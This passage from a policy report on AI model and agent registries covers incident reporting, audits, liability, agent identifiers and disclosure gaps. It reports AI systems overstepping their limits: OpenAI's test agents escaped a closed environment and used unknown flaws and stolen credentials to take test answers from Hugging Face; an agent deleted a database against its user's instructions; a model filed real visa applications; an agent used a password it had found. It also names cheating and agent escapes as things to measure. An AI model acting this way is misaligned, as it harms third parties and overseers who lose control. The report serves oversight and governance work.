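Neither Cath and Jansen nor Das and colleagues report a case in which someone used a register entry to find or correct a harm. Such cases may exist, since both studies examined what governments disclose and did not set out to look for them. An official might also fix a fault after a reader's complaint without announcing it. Still, the known exposures of harm came from other sources. The lawsuit against SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal both came before the national register, and in Canada some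 of the register's information came from earlier requests by the public and members of parliament.

Auditors with access to a system can find faults that its register entry would be unlikely to reveal. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so they could not have put this information in a register. The system that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive met all the basic requirements.

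Das and colleagues calculated from the entries in the Canadian register that Microsoft had supplied 46 of the systems, more than any other vendor. If someone found a dangerous fault in a Microsoft product, officials could use the vendor field to start looking for the departments affected.

In March 2026 the British government analysed how well published records improve the public's understanding of its algorithms and trust in them, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. Trust is a doubtful measure of success, though, because a frank entry about a badly tested system should make people trust that system less.

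### The case for taking stock

Defenders of these registers say that compiling one is useful even if the public never reads it. Canada's Treasury Board argues that a clearer view of AI across government helps departments plan and avoid duplicating work (Medicine Hat News, 2025). The US Environmental Protection Agency says in its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) that the inventory helps it understand how it is using AI. The Canadian entries offer some support for this argument, because they show that several departments have adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot that the broadcasting regulator uses. A department that wants something similar can find out whom to ask before paying for its own.

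Listing AI systems can also help with safety, because a government body has to know that it is using a banned system before it can stop. In 2024 a few Dutch bodies told the auditors that they weren't sure whether they were using systems that the EU AI Act was about to ban.

A government can inventory its AI systems without publishing the results. The Dutch auditors identified 433 systems with a questionnaire, while the public register listed only 22 of them. But publication lets outsiders see how slowly registration is going. Dutch members of parliament repeatedly complained about the small number of entries, and in response the ministries committed to a deadline for registering their high-risk systems.

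## How would a registry work with tests, audits, incident reports and liability?

The value of a registry entry depends on what other people can look up in it and what they can then do, since the entry itself doesn't make a model any safer. Some of the necessary links to tests, audits, incident reports and liability already exist in law, but none of the registries described so far has all of them.

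### One entry over a year

Suppose a country adopts a full model registry and also makes companies register products they build on a registered model. In January, the fictional company Northfield registers its model Alder before release, and the registrar issues the number M-417. The entry for version 1.0 includes Northfield's test results and a hash of the weights, which is a short code calculated from the weights file. Changing the file changes the hash, so an inspector can use it to confirm that the model on Northfield's servers is the one the company tested.

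In April, Northfield trains Alder to work alone for hours at a time. The new version is much better at hacking, so the change counts as a substantial update, and the registrar adds version 1.1 and keeps the old entry. Northfield has to give the date of the change and list the tests it repeated. It repeated the malware test, but not the test of whether Alder stays within its access limits.

In July, a bookkeeper at a haulage firm reports that Tally, an accounting agent, logged into a supplier's system with a password it had found in an email. She has never heard of Alder, so to trace the model, the registrar needs Tally's product number, a record of which model version Tally was using that day, and the activity logs from Tally's maker.

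The logs show that nobody told Tally to use the password. In August, the registrar searches for every other product built on version 1.1. This search is possible only if each product's entry gives the identifier of its underlying model. It finds 140 products. Another 60 still use version 1.0, so the registrar leaves them alone.

In October, the registrar orders Northfield to correct the fault and bars customers from giving version 1.1 access to passwords. For this, the registrar needs a status field that customers' software can check, contact details for Northfield and the 140 product makers, and an order number they can all cite. Northfield registers version 1.2 in December with a full set of new tests, and the registrar closes the order. If the fault had been more dangerous, the registrar could have suspended version 1.1 in August and investigated afterwards.

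| Step | Identifier or field needed | Nearest equivalent in law |
|---|---|---|
| Registration with test results | Model and version number, hash, tester, date of test | EU developers notify the Commission, and signatories of its code send it test reports |
| Substantial update | Previous version, date of change, tests repeated | China requires corrections within ten working days |
| User's incident report | Product number, model version in use at the time | Reporting duties for developers and providers, not users |
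| Search for affected products | Underlying model's identifier in each product's entry | Chinese apps must display the number of the filed model they call |
| Corrective order | Status, contacts, order number | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |

Outside China, the search for affected products is the weakest step. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose an "agent bill of materials", which would list the models an agent uses, the evaluations it has been through and the company that provides it. This would make the search possible for agents, but it would be voluntary and wouldn't cover other products.

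### Why test results age

A test result is hard to interpret without knowing who ran the test and on which version. Northfield's engineers know Alder best but have the most to lose from a bad result. Outside testers are more independent, but they often have to use the same online interface as customers. Hadfield points out that they then can't see how much filters or later training contribute to an answer. They also can't easily tell whether the company has since changed the model or sent a question to a different one. Without the weights, they can't calculate the hash, so an inspector would have to do that at Northfield's offices.

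Test results go out of date even when a model's weights stay the same, because users connect the model to new tools and discover new ways around its safeguards. Any test also covers only some of the ways a model can fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compared InjecAgent, a widely cited test of AI agents, with its own catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases all involve an attacker and cover only three of the twelve parts of a system where the catalogue records problems. The catalogue also contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. An agent could pass every InjecAgent case and still cause one of these failures, such as the one on the programming platform Replit, where a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything.

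A registrar could ask developers to report the date, the version tested, and the tools and time allowed alongside each result, and could flag any test the developer hadn't repeated since the last substantial update. Officials reading Alder's entry in April would then have seen that nobody had tested whether version 1.1 respected access limits.

### Reports after release

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu also propose "model deployment cards", regular reports on how a company's models behave in use. The idea came from a workshop in August 2026. A company might publish a card after each financial quarter and share some details only with auditors or regulators.

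The external part of a card could cover misuse, incidents reported to the police, attempts to get past safeguards, and how often the model cheated or overstated its work. The internal part would cover the company's own use of its models, and might include the share of code the models write, attempts by agents to escape, signs of agents colluding, and the number of employees with access to the weights.

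Deployment cards could show how much people use each model, which incident catalogues don't record. Kumar and colleagues say their catalogue can't be used to estimate failure rates because it has no count of agents in use. Forty escapes would be a rate of 1 in 50,000 over 2 million runs, but 1 in 500 over 20,000 runs. If the cards gave usage figures for each registered version, a registrar could also check whether an update had made a model worse.

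The figures would still depend on how hard each company looked, so the company with the best monitoring might report the most escapes. Hadfield and colleagues expect that once one developer publishes a card, social pressure will make others follow. But the first company to publish bad numbers may look worse than competitors that publish nothing, so voluntary cards could contain mostly flattering measures. The closest legal equivalents are the quarterly risk summaries for California and New York, which are confidential and needn't include counts.

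### Incident databases and legal reports

Anyone can submit a report to the public AI Incident Database. It covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Each incident has a number, an idea borrowed partly from CVE, the shared list of software vulnerabilities, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). Incident numbers had reached at least 1,697 by September 2026.

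The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news stories about AI. The monitor separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm plausibly could have occurred. The two collections probably overlap a good deal, and both miss events that nobody makes public.

The law can require reports of some of those events. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since adopted reporting requirements with essentially the same narrow definition of an incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met that definition.

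In the best-known escape, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Californian officials said the incident didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as the first test of whether the EU will enforce its rules.

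Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify the EU. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the act. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear. The act's definition of a serious incident requires death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding.

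The EU separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. They have two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, ten if someone dies and 15 in other cases, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The Commission issued a draft reporting template in September 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The reporting duty will probably have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules begin in December 2027.

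In October 2026, American federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a broader definition. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the example of a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Nobody was hurt, so the state laws would be unlikely to cover it.

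### The SAFE proposal

On August 4, 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential reporting scheme for companies. The alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The scheme is meant for learning, not enforcement, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), and is modeled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation.

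Members would report when an AI system broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. Under the draft timetable in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, file a confidential report within four business days, publish the preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days.

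Under the draft, a company must report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. This would close a gap in the state laws, since test escapes are the kind of incident that has gone unreported. But companies could decline to join, and governments could take part only as observers, without control.

| Source of reports | Who reports | What helps to identify the model | Status |
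|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Whatever the public source mentions | Voluntary and public |
| OECD monitor | Nobody directly; it uses news stories | Fields for the model's properties | Public |
| State laws | Frontier developers | The developer's description | In force in California; 2027 in New York and Illinois |
| EU rules for the most powerful models | Their providers | The provider's earlier notice about the model | In force |
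| Federal guidance on control incidents | Developers | Logs that it tells developers to keep | Voluntary |
| SAFE | Member organisations | Prompts, tool calls, identities and permissions | Draft; reports confidential |

### Matching reports to entries

Few of these reports could be matched reliably to a registry entry today. The public databases don't hold activity logs, details of the system or information about its tools, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). For example, Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database is about a Californian police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman. The incident's title names the supplier, Flock Safety, but no AI model. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that links a new report to an existing incident with a similar meaning. That would help editors find duplicates, but matching reports by meaning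 can't show which version of a model was running.

A New York incident report doesn't have to include a model number, and the state's register lists only developers. The EU is in a better position because its AI Office receives incident reports and also handles the notices about individual models.

Users' reports matter because automatic monitoring misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But like the bookkeeper, users usually know a product's name and not which model it uses. The product's maker has to identify the model, and must keep logs long enough to do so. Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July and the company noticed only in late September. A developer can release several versions in that time, so the registrar must keep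 the old entries.

When several agents contribute to an accident, the report needs an identifier for each. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft template for assuming that an incident involves a single failure of a single system. Officials also have to decide how to count incidents. If version 1.1 misused passwords in 30 products, a registrar could record 30 incidents or one incident with 30 reports, and Alder's record would look very different depending on the choice.

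Some harmful models will have no registry entry. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) describe a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The models ran locally, so their developers would have had no logs to report from. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. A victim could still describe what the worm did without knowing which model it used.

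### Audits and regulatory markets

For many AI risks, auditors have no adequate standard to check a model against, and Hadfield thinks governments don't know enough to write one. She also objects to letting AI companies write it, because they would then decide how much risk the public has to accept. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets" instead.

In such a market, the government sets the required outcome. For example, it might require that a model make it no easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. It licenses several private regulators, and each works out its own tests and technical requirements. Northfield has to hire one of them and meet its requirements. The government checks whether the private regulators achieve the outcome and can suspend or revoke their licences.

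Hadfield compares private AI regulators with FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Unlike FINRA, the AI regulators would compete for customers. She expects competition to attract investment in better tests. It would also make the threat of closing a bad regulator believable, because its customers could move to another.

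A model registry would give the government a list of the models that need a private regulator. If each entry named the regulator, the version it had examined and any linked incidents, officials could compare the regulators' records. They could also see whether Northfield had changed regulators a week after failing a test.

Private regulators could win customers by being lenient. Hadfield replies that a regulator would lose its whole business if the government found it had missed the required outcome. This is convincing for frequent failures, such as self-driving car crashes, but much less so for biological weapons, because a careless regulator could have a perfect record for years before a disaster. The government would have to repeat some of the tests itself, which takes the expertise it lacked in the first place. There are also few frontier developers, so a regulator with two or three of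 them as customers might be reluctant to fail one.

AI companies already hire outside testers, but licensed competition between regulators is only a proposal.

### False and missing entries as evidence

A registry entry is a dated record of what a company told the government. Suppose criminals use Alder to attack a bank, and Northfield's entry leaves out the malware result that was in the company's own test log. The bank's lawyers could use the omission to argue that Northfield knew about the danger and hid it. If the entries were confidential, the bank would probably need a court's help to get a copy.

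A missing entry would usually be weaker evidence. It would show that Northfield broke the registration law, which might help the bank prove carelessness, but the bank would still have to prove that the carelessness caused its loss. Even an honest entry could hurt Northfield in court by showing that it sold Alder after finding the malware problem.

A registry entry would help less in a criminal case. Fischer and Presta explain that the main American law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. A registry could identify the company behind an agent, but it couldn't prove that anyone there intended the break-in.

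Hoefer argues that insurers could learn from incident records which precautions reduce risk. An insurer could also refuse to cover an accounting product unless its maker gave the registration number of the underlying model, and could dispute a claim if the number was false. This would put pressure on companies that have little fear of a fine, much as journal editors did by refusing to publish unregistered clinical trials. None of the laws described here requires this.

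The threat of lawsuits can also make companies less candid, because a claimant can learn from a frank incident report what failed and when engineers knew. GovAI therefore recommends trying safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early. Axios notes that SAFE has no such formal protection. A sensible compromise would be to keep the early report out of court but let victims obtain the underlying logs, so that a company couldn't hide evidence by reporting it.

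### The missing common identifier

These schemes share no common identifier for AI models. China issues its own filing numbers, New York lists companies, and both the AI Incident Database and Kumar and colleagues number events. A model's commercial name is a poor substitute because a developer can change the model and keep the name.

Every car has a vehicle identification number that the police, insurers and garages can all use. A similar number for AI models could combine codes for the developer, the model and the version, with a hash stored alongside. The hash alone wouldn't be enough, because it changes when a model is compressed to run on a laptop, even though the model behaves much the same. It also changes with further training, which can make the model behave very differently. The record for each altered copy would therefore need a field naming the model it came from, and the registry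 would rely on someone filling it in honestly.

A product may also route each request to one of several models. Its entry would have to list them all, and its logs would have to record which one handled the request that caused the harm.

### Recognition between countries

Under mutual recognition, one country would accept another's registration or test, so a developer wouldn't have to repeat everything. Accepting a foreign identifier would be the easiest step, because a country could do so without judging whether the model is safe. If Japan and Britain both recorded the model Alder as M-417, Japanese officials could learn of a British suspension the same day.

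Accepting another country's tests would be harder, since governments want to know different things. An American official, for example, would learn little about biological weapons from a pass under the Chinese standard. Accepting another government's orders would be harder still, because it would let foreign officials take a product off the domestic market.

New York can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, which is the nearest existing provision but works only within one country. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses across borders. It would begin with shared categories of incident and a secure way to send reports, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow,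 but the governments set no timetable. NIST, the American standards agency, has also listed information sharing as future work in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). If the pilot goes ahead, adding a model and version number to each report would be a small extra step and would let officials in one country check whether the same model had failed in another.

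## How can an AI agent be identified and registered?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its servers. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was among the victims, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Four days later OpenAI learned that the agents were its own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21 that it had been testing how well its models could hack. The models were working on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym in a closed environment, where they could do little online except install software packages through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers. They then used stolen credentials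 and other previously unknown flaws to take the answers from Hugging Face's production database.

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a registry limited to public models would not have listed it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. They learned what the agents had done, but OpenAI made the connection to its own models. On July 19 OpenAI discovered the attack on its package server and began cancelling the credentials its models had taken. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials too. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and Willison notes that OpenAI realised only then that the two incidents were the same.

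OpenAI could make this connection because it was investigating its own network, and it then published its findings. A criminal gang would not have investigated itself or published the results. Hadfield and colleagues also worry about agents that have no principal and run on computers that nobody monitors closely.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He argues that the company created a public nuisance by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and he wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing and seeks $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc,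 2026). A nonprofit has also sued over the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Law360).

California alleges in its complaint that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

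Everyone agrees whose agents they were, so the dispute is about OpenAI's safeguards. Even with a known defendant, the state had trouble getting evidence. Stanciuc reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered a September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. An investigator who can identify an agent's owner has someone to question but still needs the logs.

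### What should get an entry?

A registrar can give a company one number and expect it to refer to the same company ten years later. AI agents are much less stable. Hadfield and colleagues point out that someone can fork an agent into different versions, clone it or merge it with another. They add that an ID system has to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years.

A shop also cannot recognise an agent by its behaviour. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, rules this out because an agent can respond differently to the same instruction on different occasions.

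The choice of registrable unit therefore matters more for agents than for models. Suppose a fictional shopping assistant called Porter has a million users, and each user's assistant starts twenty sub-agents a day to compare prices or read reviews:

1,000,000 × 20 = 20,000,000 sub-agents a day

20,000,000 × 365 = 7.3 billion a year

| One entry for each | Entries in the first year | What an investigator could learn | What would be missing |
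|---|---|---|---|
| Agent type | 1 | Who made Porter | Who was using it |
| Principal | 1 million | Whom to sue | Which product and which copy acted |
| Running copy | 7.3 billion, for the sub-agents alone | Exactly which copy acted | Any realistic chance of checking the entries |

The 7.3 billion entries would be easy to store but hard to check. At a kilobyte each, they would take up 7.3 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive, but about 230 would arrive every second. In under seven hours, Porter's sub-agents would outnumber all the companies on the British register, and Companies House struggled to check even that many companies.

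A workable registry would probably have permanent entries for the product and its principals, and leave the company that operates the running copies to record them. Porter's operator would number each copy automatically, link it to the user's entry and keep the logs. Governments similarly register a car and its keeper but not each journey. However, investigators would depend on logs kept by the operator, which may be the company they are investigating.

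Cloned and merged agents would still be awkward to register. If a user clones an agent, the clone can keep the same principal until the user sells it. If two companies merge their agents into one, the registry needs a rule about which company is responsible for it. Hadfield and colleagues say that an ID system should track an agent's ancestry and permissions over time, but that alone wouldn't divide the blame between two owners.

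### Agent IDs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs for running copies of an AI system, which it calls instances. An instance is roughly one user's session with a chatbot. If the user asks for a second version of an answer and continues from both, there are two instances, because each can now behave differently.

An ID consists of an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string, such as "porter-4:8831907", in which "porter-4" identifies the system and "8831907" the instance. The attributes are any other useful information about the system or instance. The paper tentatively suggests that an ID should link to the system's documentation, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

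These family links matter when an agent delegates. In one of the paper's scenarios, a criminal tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents with several different AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and then, through the company running it, to the user. The paper acknowledges that police could instead trace internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time. The IDs would not help if the criminal ran the sub-agents on his own computer and gave them no IDs, unless the telephone company refused to connect agents without IDs.

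A shop that receives an ID also has to know that it is genuine. An encrypted connection prevents an attacker from altering the ID on its way to the shop. A digital signature prevents an attacker from inventing an ID and attributing it to a reputable company. A cryptographic link between the ID and the agent's messages can prevent an attacker from attaching a real ID to a different agent. None of these measures ensures that the ID's contents are accurate. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original documentation, so a genuine ID could have linked to an outdated description.

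People who run their own agents have no company to issue them an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues security certificates to websites. That would keep hobbyists from being excluded. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, and a similar service for agents would provide equally little information about who the applicant is.

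*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates three functions that people often expect an ID to perform at once. Identity binding ties an agent to a legal person. Certification provides a checkable claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether a human reviews its actions. The agent ID holds and presents both. An agent can have either without the other. For example, Northfield, the fictional developer, could have an agent with a well-verified owner but no safety tests.

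Certification has failed before. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking their privacy policies. The paper cites evidence that websites with a seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. Untrustworthy sites have more reason to buy a seal, and a lax certifier will attract them.

The 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. Under its proposal, services could slow down agents without IDs but not block them.

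### The workshop design

The August 2026 workshop brought together 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators to design a way to trace agents. Hadfield, a senior author of the 2025 paper, hosted it with the Center for AI Safety, so the similarities between the workshop and the paper are unsurprising.

Suppose a dental practice, Harbour Dental, uses an AI agent called Porter to buy supplies. The practice first proves its identity to a third-party registry, which neither the practice nor the shops run, and registers Porter there. The registry then issues Porter with pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. They are pseudonymous because they don't reveal the practice's name, and pairwise because each is used only between Porter and one shop.

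The registry also stores an agent profile. Hadfield and colleagues expect its details to vary between industries, but want four parts to become standard.

| Part of the profile | What it covers | Example for Harbour Dental |
|---|---|---|
| Agent bill of materials | Underlying models, evaluations and the agent's provider | Porter 4, running on Alder 1.2, with links to the tests of both |
| Principal | The legal person the agent acts for | Harbour Dental Ltd |
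| Authorisation | What the agent may do, and who approved it | Orders up to £2,000, approved by the practice manager |
| Other fields | Anything the setting calls for, such as the agent's purpose | Buying furniture and medical supplies |

A business can ignore an agent's identity, confirm only that the agent has a valid identifier, or ask for particular parts of the profile. A shop selling one chair for cash up front might not check at all. Before allowing a large transfer, a bank could ask who the principal is and whether the agent has permission to move the money. Agents renting AI chips or ordering biological materials would also face stricter demands.

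#### One agent at two shops

Hadfield and colleagues don't prescribe a formula for the identifiers. Online sign-in services often make theirs with a hash, and an agent registry could do the same:

identifier = H(secret, agent, shop)

H is the hash function, "secret" is a number known only to the registry, and the other two inputs are the agent's record number and the shop's name. The same inputs always produce the same code, but it isn't practical to work out the inputs from the code.

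When Porter orders chairs, the furniture shop receives the identifier 71c9. When it orders gloves, the medical supplier receives e408. Next month the furniture shop sees 71c9 again and knows that the same customer has returned, so it can offer credit or refuse service. If the two shops compare their customer lists, they find no match. (Real identifiers would be much longer.)

In this example the shops could still work out the connection, because both deliver to the dental practice. Payment details would also reveal it. Pairwise identifiers hide more when an agent only gathers information, for instance by asking ten suppliers for quotes without any of them knowing that it is asking the others.

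Suppose the chairs arrive and Harbour Dental never pays. The furniture shop doesn't know the buyer's name and has only the identifier 71c9 and its records of the order. Under the workshop design, a neutral third party can hold the sensitive data in escrow and release it only through due process of law if the agent has caused harm. The shop would take its evidence to court, and the court would order the third party to look up the agent's record and name the principal behind 71c9, Harbour Dental Ltd. If the court suspects a wider fraud, it could also ask for the agent's other identifiers, find e408 and learn that the glove supplier has not been paid either.

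Going to court is expensive when the shop only wants to recover the price of a few chairs. In small disputes like this, a registry could forward the shop's complaint to the practice without telling the shop the practice's name, and take further steps only if the practice ignored the complaint.

#### Where the design would fail

A registry can trace an agent only to whoever registered it. A fraudster could pay someone else to register the agent, as happens with front directors on the British company register. A careless registry might also attract customers, as a lenient private regulator could. Hadfield and colleagues see it as an advantage that the scheme needs no new law or government body, because companies could begin with existing technical standards. But someone would still have to decide which registries to trust, and a court might be unable to compel a registry abroad to cooperate.

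The design would also have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody would have registered a test agent for breaking into another company, and an agent using stolen credentials appears to be their owner. It would have been more useful for OpenAI to number every running copy and log its network traffic, because OpenAI could have searched the log as soon as Hugging Face announced the attack.

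Agent IDs are therefore most useful for making ordinary commerce safer, where principals have a reason to register because they want the counterparty's trust. They could also help indirectly against hidden agents if enough legitimate agents had IDs, because a bank could then treat an agent without an ID as suspicious.

### What developers have built or drafted

Several technical schemes already give agents some form of identity. Most prove control of a cryptographic key, a secret number that lets its holder sign messages. A signature shows that the key's holder is the same as last time, but it doesn't establish the holder's legal identity or whether the agent behaves safely.

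The most detailed registry design is Drake (2026), *Agent Identity Registry System*, a draft submitted by an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, and Drake's company, 1id.com, is building a version of the system. Competing registrars would enrol agents and a single operator would keep the central record, as with web addresses. Each agent would receive a permanent identifier that nobody could reassign or administratively revoke.

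The draft's main safeguard is a hardware requirement. At its two highest levels of assurance, every identity needs its own security chip or hardware token, so someone who wants a thousand fake agents would have to buy a thousand devices. At the lowest level, software is enough, so anyone could create as many identities as they liked. Porter's twenty million daily sub-agents can't each have a chip, so they would have to act under the identity of the agent that started them or use a lower level.

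Drake designed the system primarily for "non-human entities", and a human operator is optional. A shop could therefore be certain that it was dealing with the same agent as last week but still have nobody to sue if something went wrong. Under the draft, the registry is meant only to record that an identity continues, while others judge the agent's behaviour.

ERC-8004 is a 2025 proposal for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain. An agent's entry is a token, and whoever holds the key to the token controls the entry. Customers can post feedback about the agent in a second registry, and outside checkers can post results in a third. Anyone can register without proving a legal identity. A dishonest operator could create fake customers to praise its agent. ERC-8004 acknowledges that it cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

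*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that is closer to a catalogue of software. Each version of an agent has a standard description, links to evidence such as test results, and a history that nobody can change undetected. The planned states include active, deprecated and revoked, and searches take an agent's state into account by default. The paper also proposes that publishers sign their entries. Of all these schemes, AgentHub comes nearest to recording safe behaviour, because the evidence belongs to a particular version. But the evidence is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and an entry covers the software, not the customer using it.

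Agent cards are simpler still. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that lets agents from different companies communicate, an agent's provider publishes a short file with the agent's name, its skills and the address where others can reach it. The card may carry a signature, but an unsigned card shows only that someone posted this information at the card's web address.

Many companies keep their own directories of agents, using products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. Engineers often treat an agent like any other program on the company's machines and give it a certificate to present when it needs access to something. *AI Identity* also describes a design whose credentials name both the agent and its owner, so each action can be traced to a person. These directories can work very well inside one company, because the company already knows its staff and can check the entries, but an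 outside supplier can't search them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* similarly concludes that the current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. Stressing this gap helps the paper promote its own legal architecture, but none of the schemes above contradicts its conclusion.

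Two research projects link AI systems to a person. *AICID* (2026) presents a working prototype of a registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each system gets a number and a public page listing its underlying model, version and human operator. A journal could ask for the number when someone submits a paper. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) uses biometrics to tie a person to an agent, and adds a cryptographic proof of which program ran. The proof would expose a secret swap of the agent's code, but it wouldn't show that the original code was safe, and any update would produce a different program to identify.

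| Scheme | Control of a key | Legal identity | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake's IETF draft | Yes, with hardware at the higher levels | No | No, by design |
| ERC-8004 | Yes | No | No, though it can hold ratings and outside checks |
| AgentHub | Yes, if the publisher signs | No | Partly, through evidence about one version |
| Agent card | Only if signed | No, although it can name a provider | No |
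| Company directory | Yes | Known inside the company | No |
| *AICID* | Not part of the minimum record | Names an operator | No |
| *Binding Agent ID* | Yes | Ties the agent to a person's biometrics | No, but proves which code ran |

A registry could combine all three. For example, a registrar could verify Harbour Dental's legal identity and then link it to a key that Porter uses. Evidence of safe behaviour would still have to come from tests.

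### What developers disclose about their agents

An agent profile is useful only if developers supply the facts to fill it. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 fields about safety (56%). Only four of the agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

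The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes safety disclosure as "dangerously lagging". This fairly describes what the public can see, but the researchers relied on published material and letters to the companies and did not test the agents. A blank field may therefore mean that a company did a thorough evaluation privately or that it did none. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry. According to the AI Agent Index, 23% had responded by publication, but companies sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A voluntary registry with the same questions would probably have many of the same blanks.

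The gaps matter more for agents that operate a web browser. The AI Agent Index places these agents in the top two of its five levels of autonomy, where the user has little chance to step in midway. They are also the agents most likely to visit an online shop whose owner knows nothing about them.

Nearly all 30 agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a fault in one model family could affect many agents at once.

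Staufer and colleagues also found that most of the agents do not tell users or third parties by default that they are AI, so a shop may mistake an agent for a person and not ask for its ID.

### Privacy and the burden on people

An agent that shops, books travel and answers email for someone will leave a fairly complete record of that person's life. If it used one fixed ID everywhere, businesses could track it as they track people with cookies. Chan and colleagues point out that advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence particular agents and, through them, their users. Pairwise identifiers, which give the agent a different ID for each business, prevent much of this, but the registry can still link the IDs and so holds the sensitive information.

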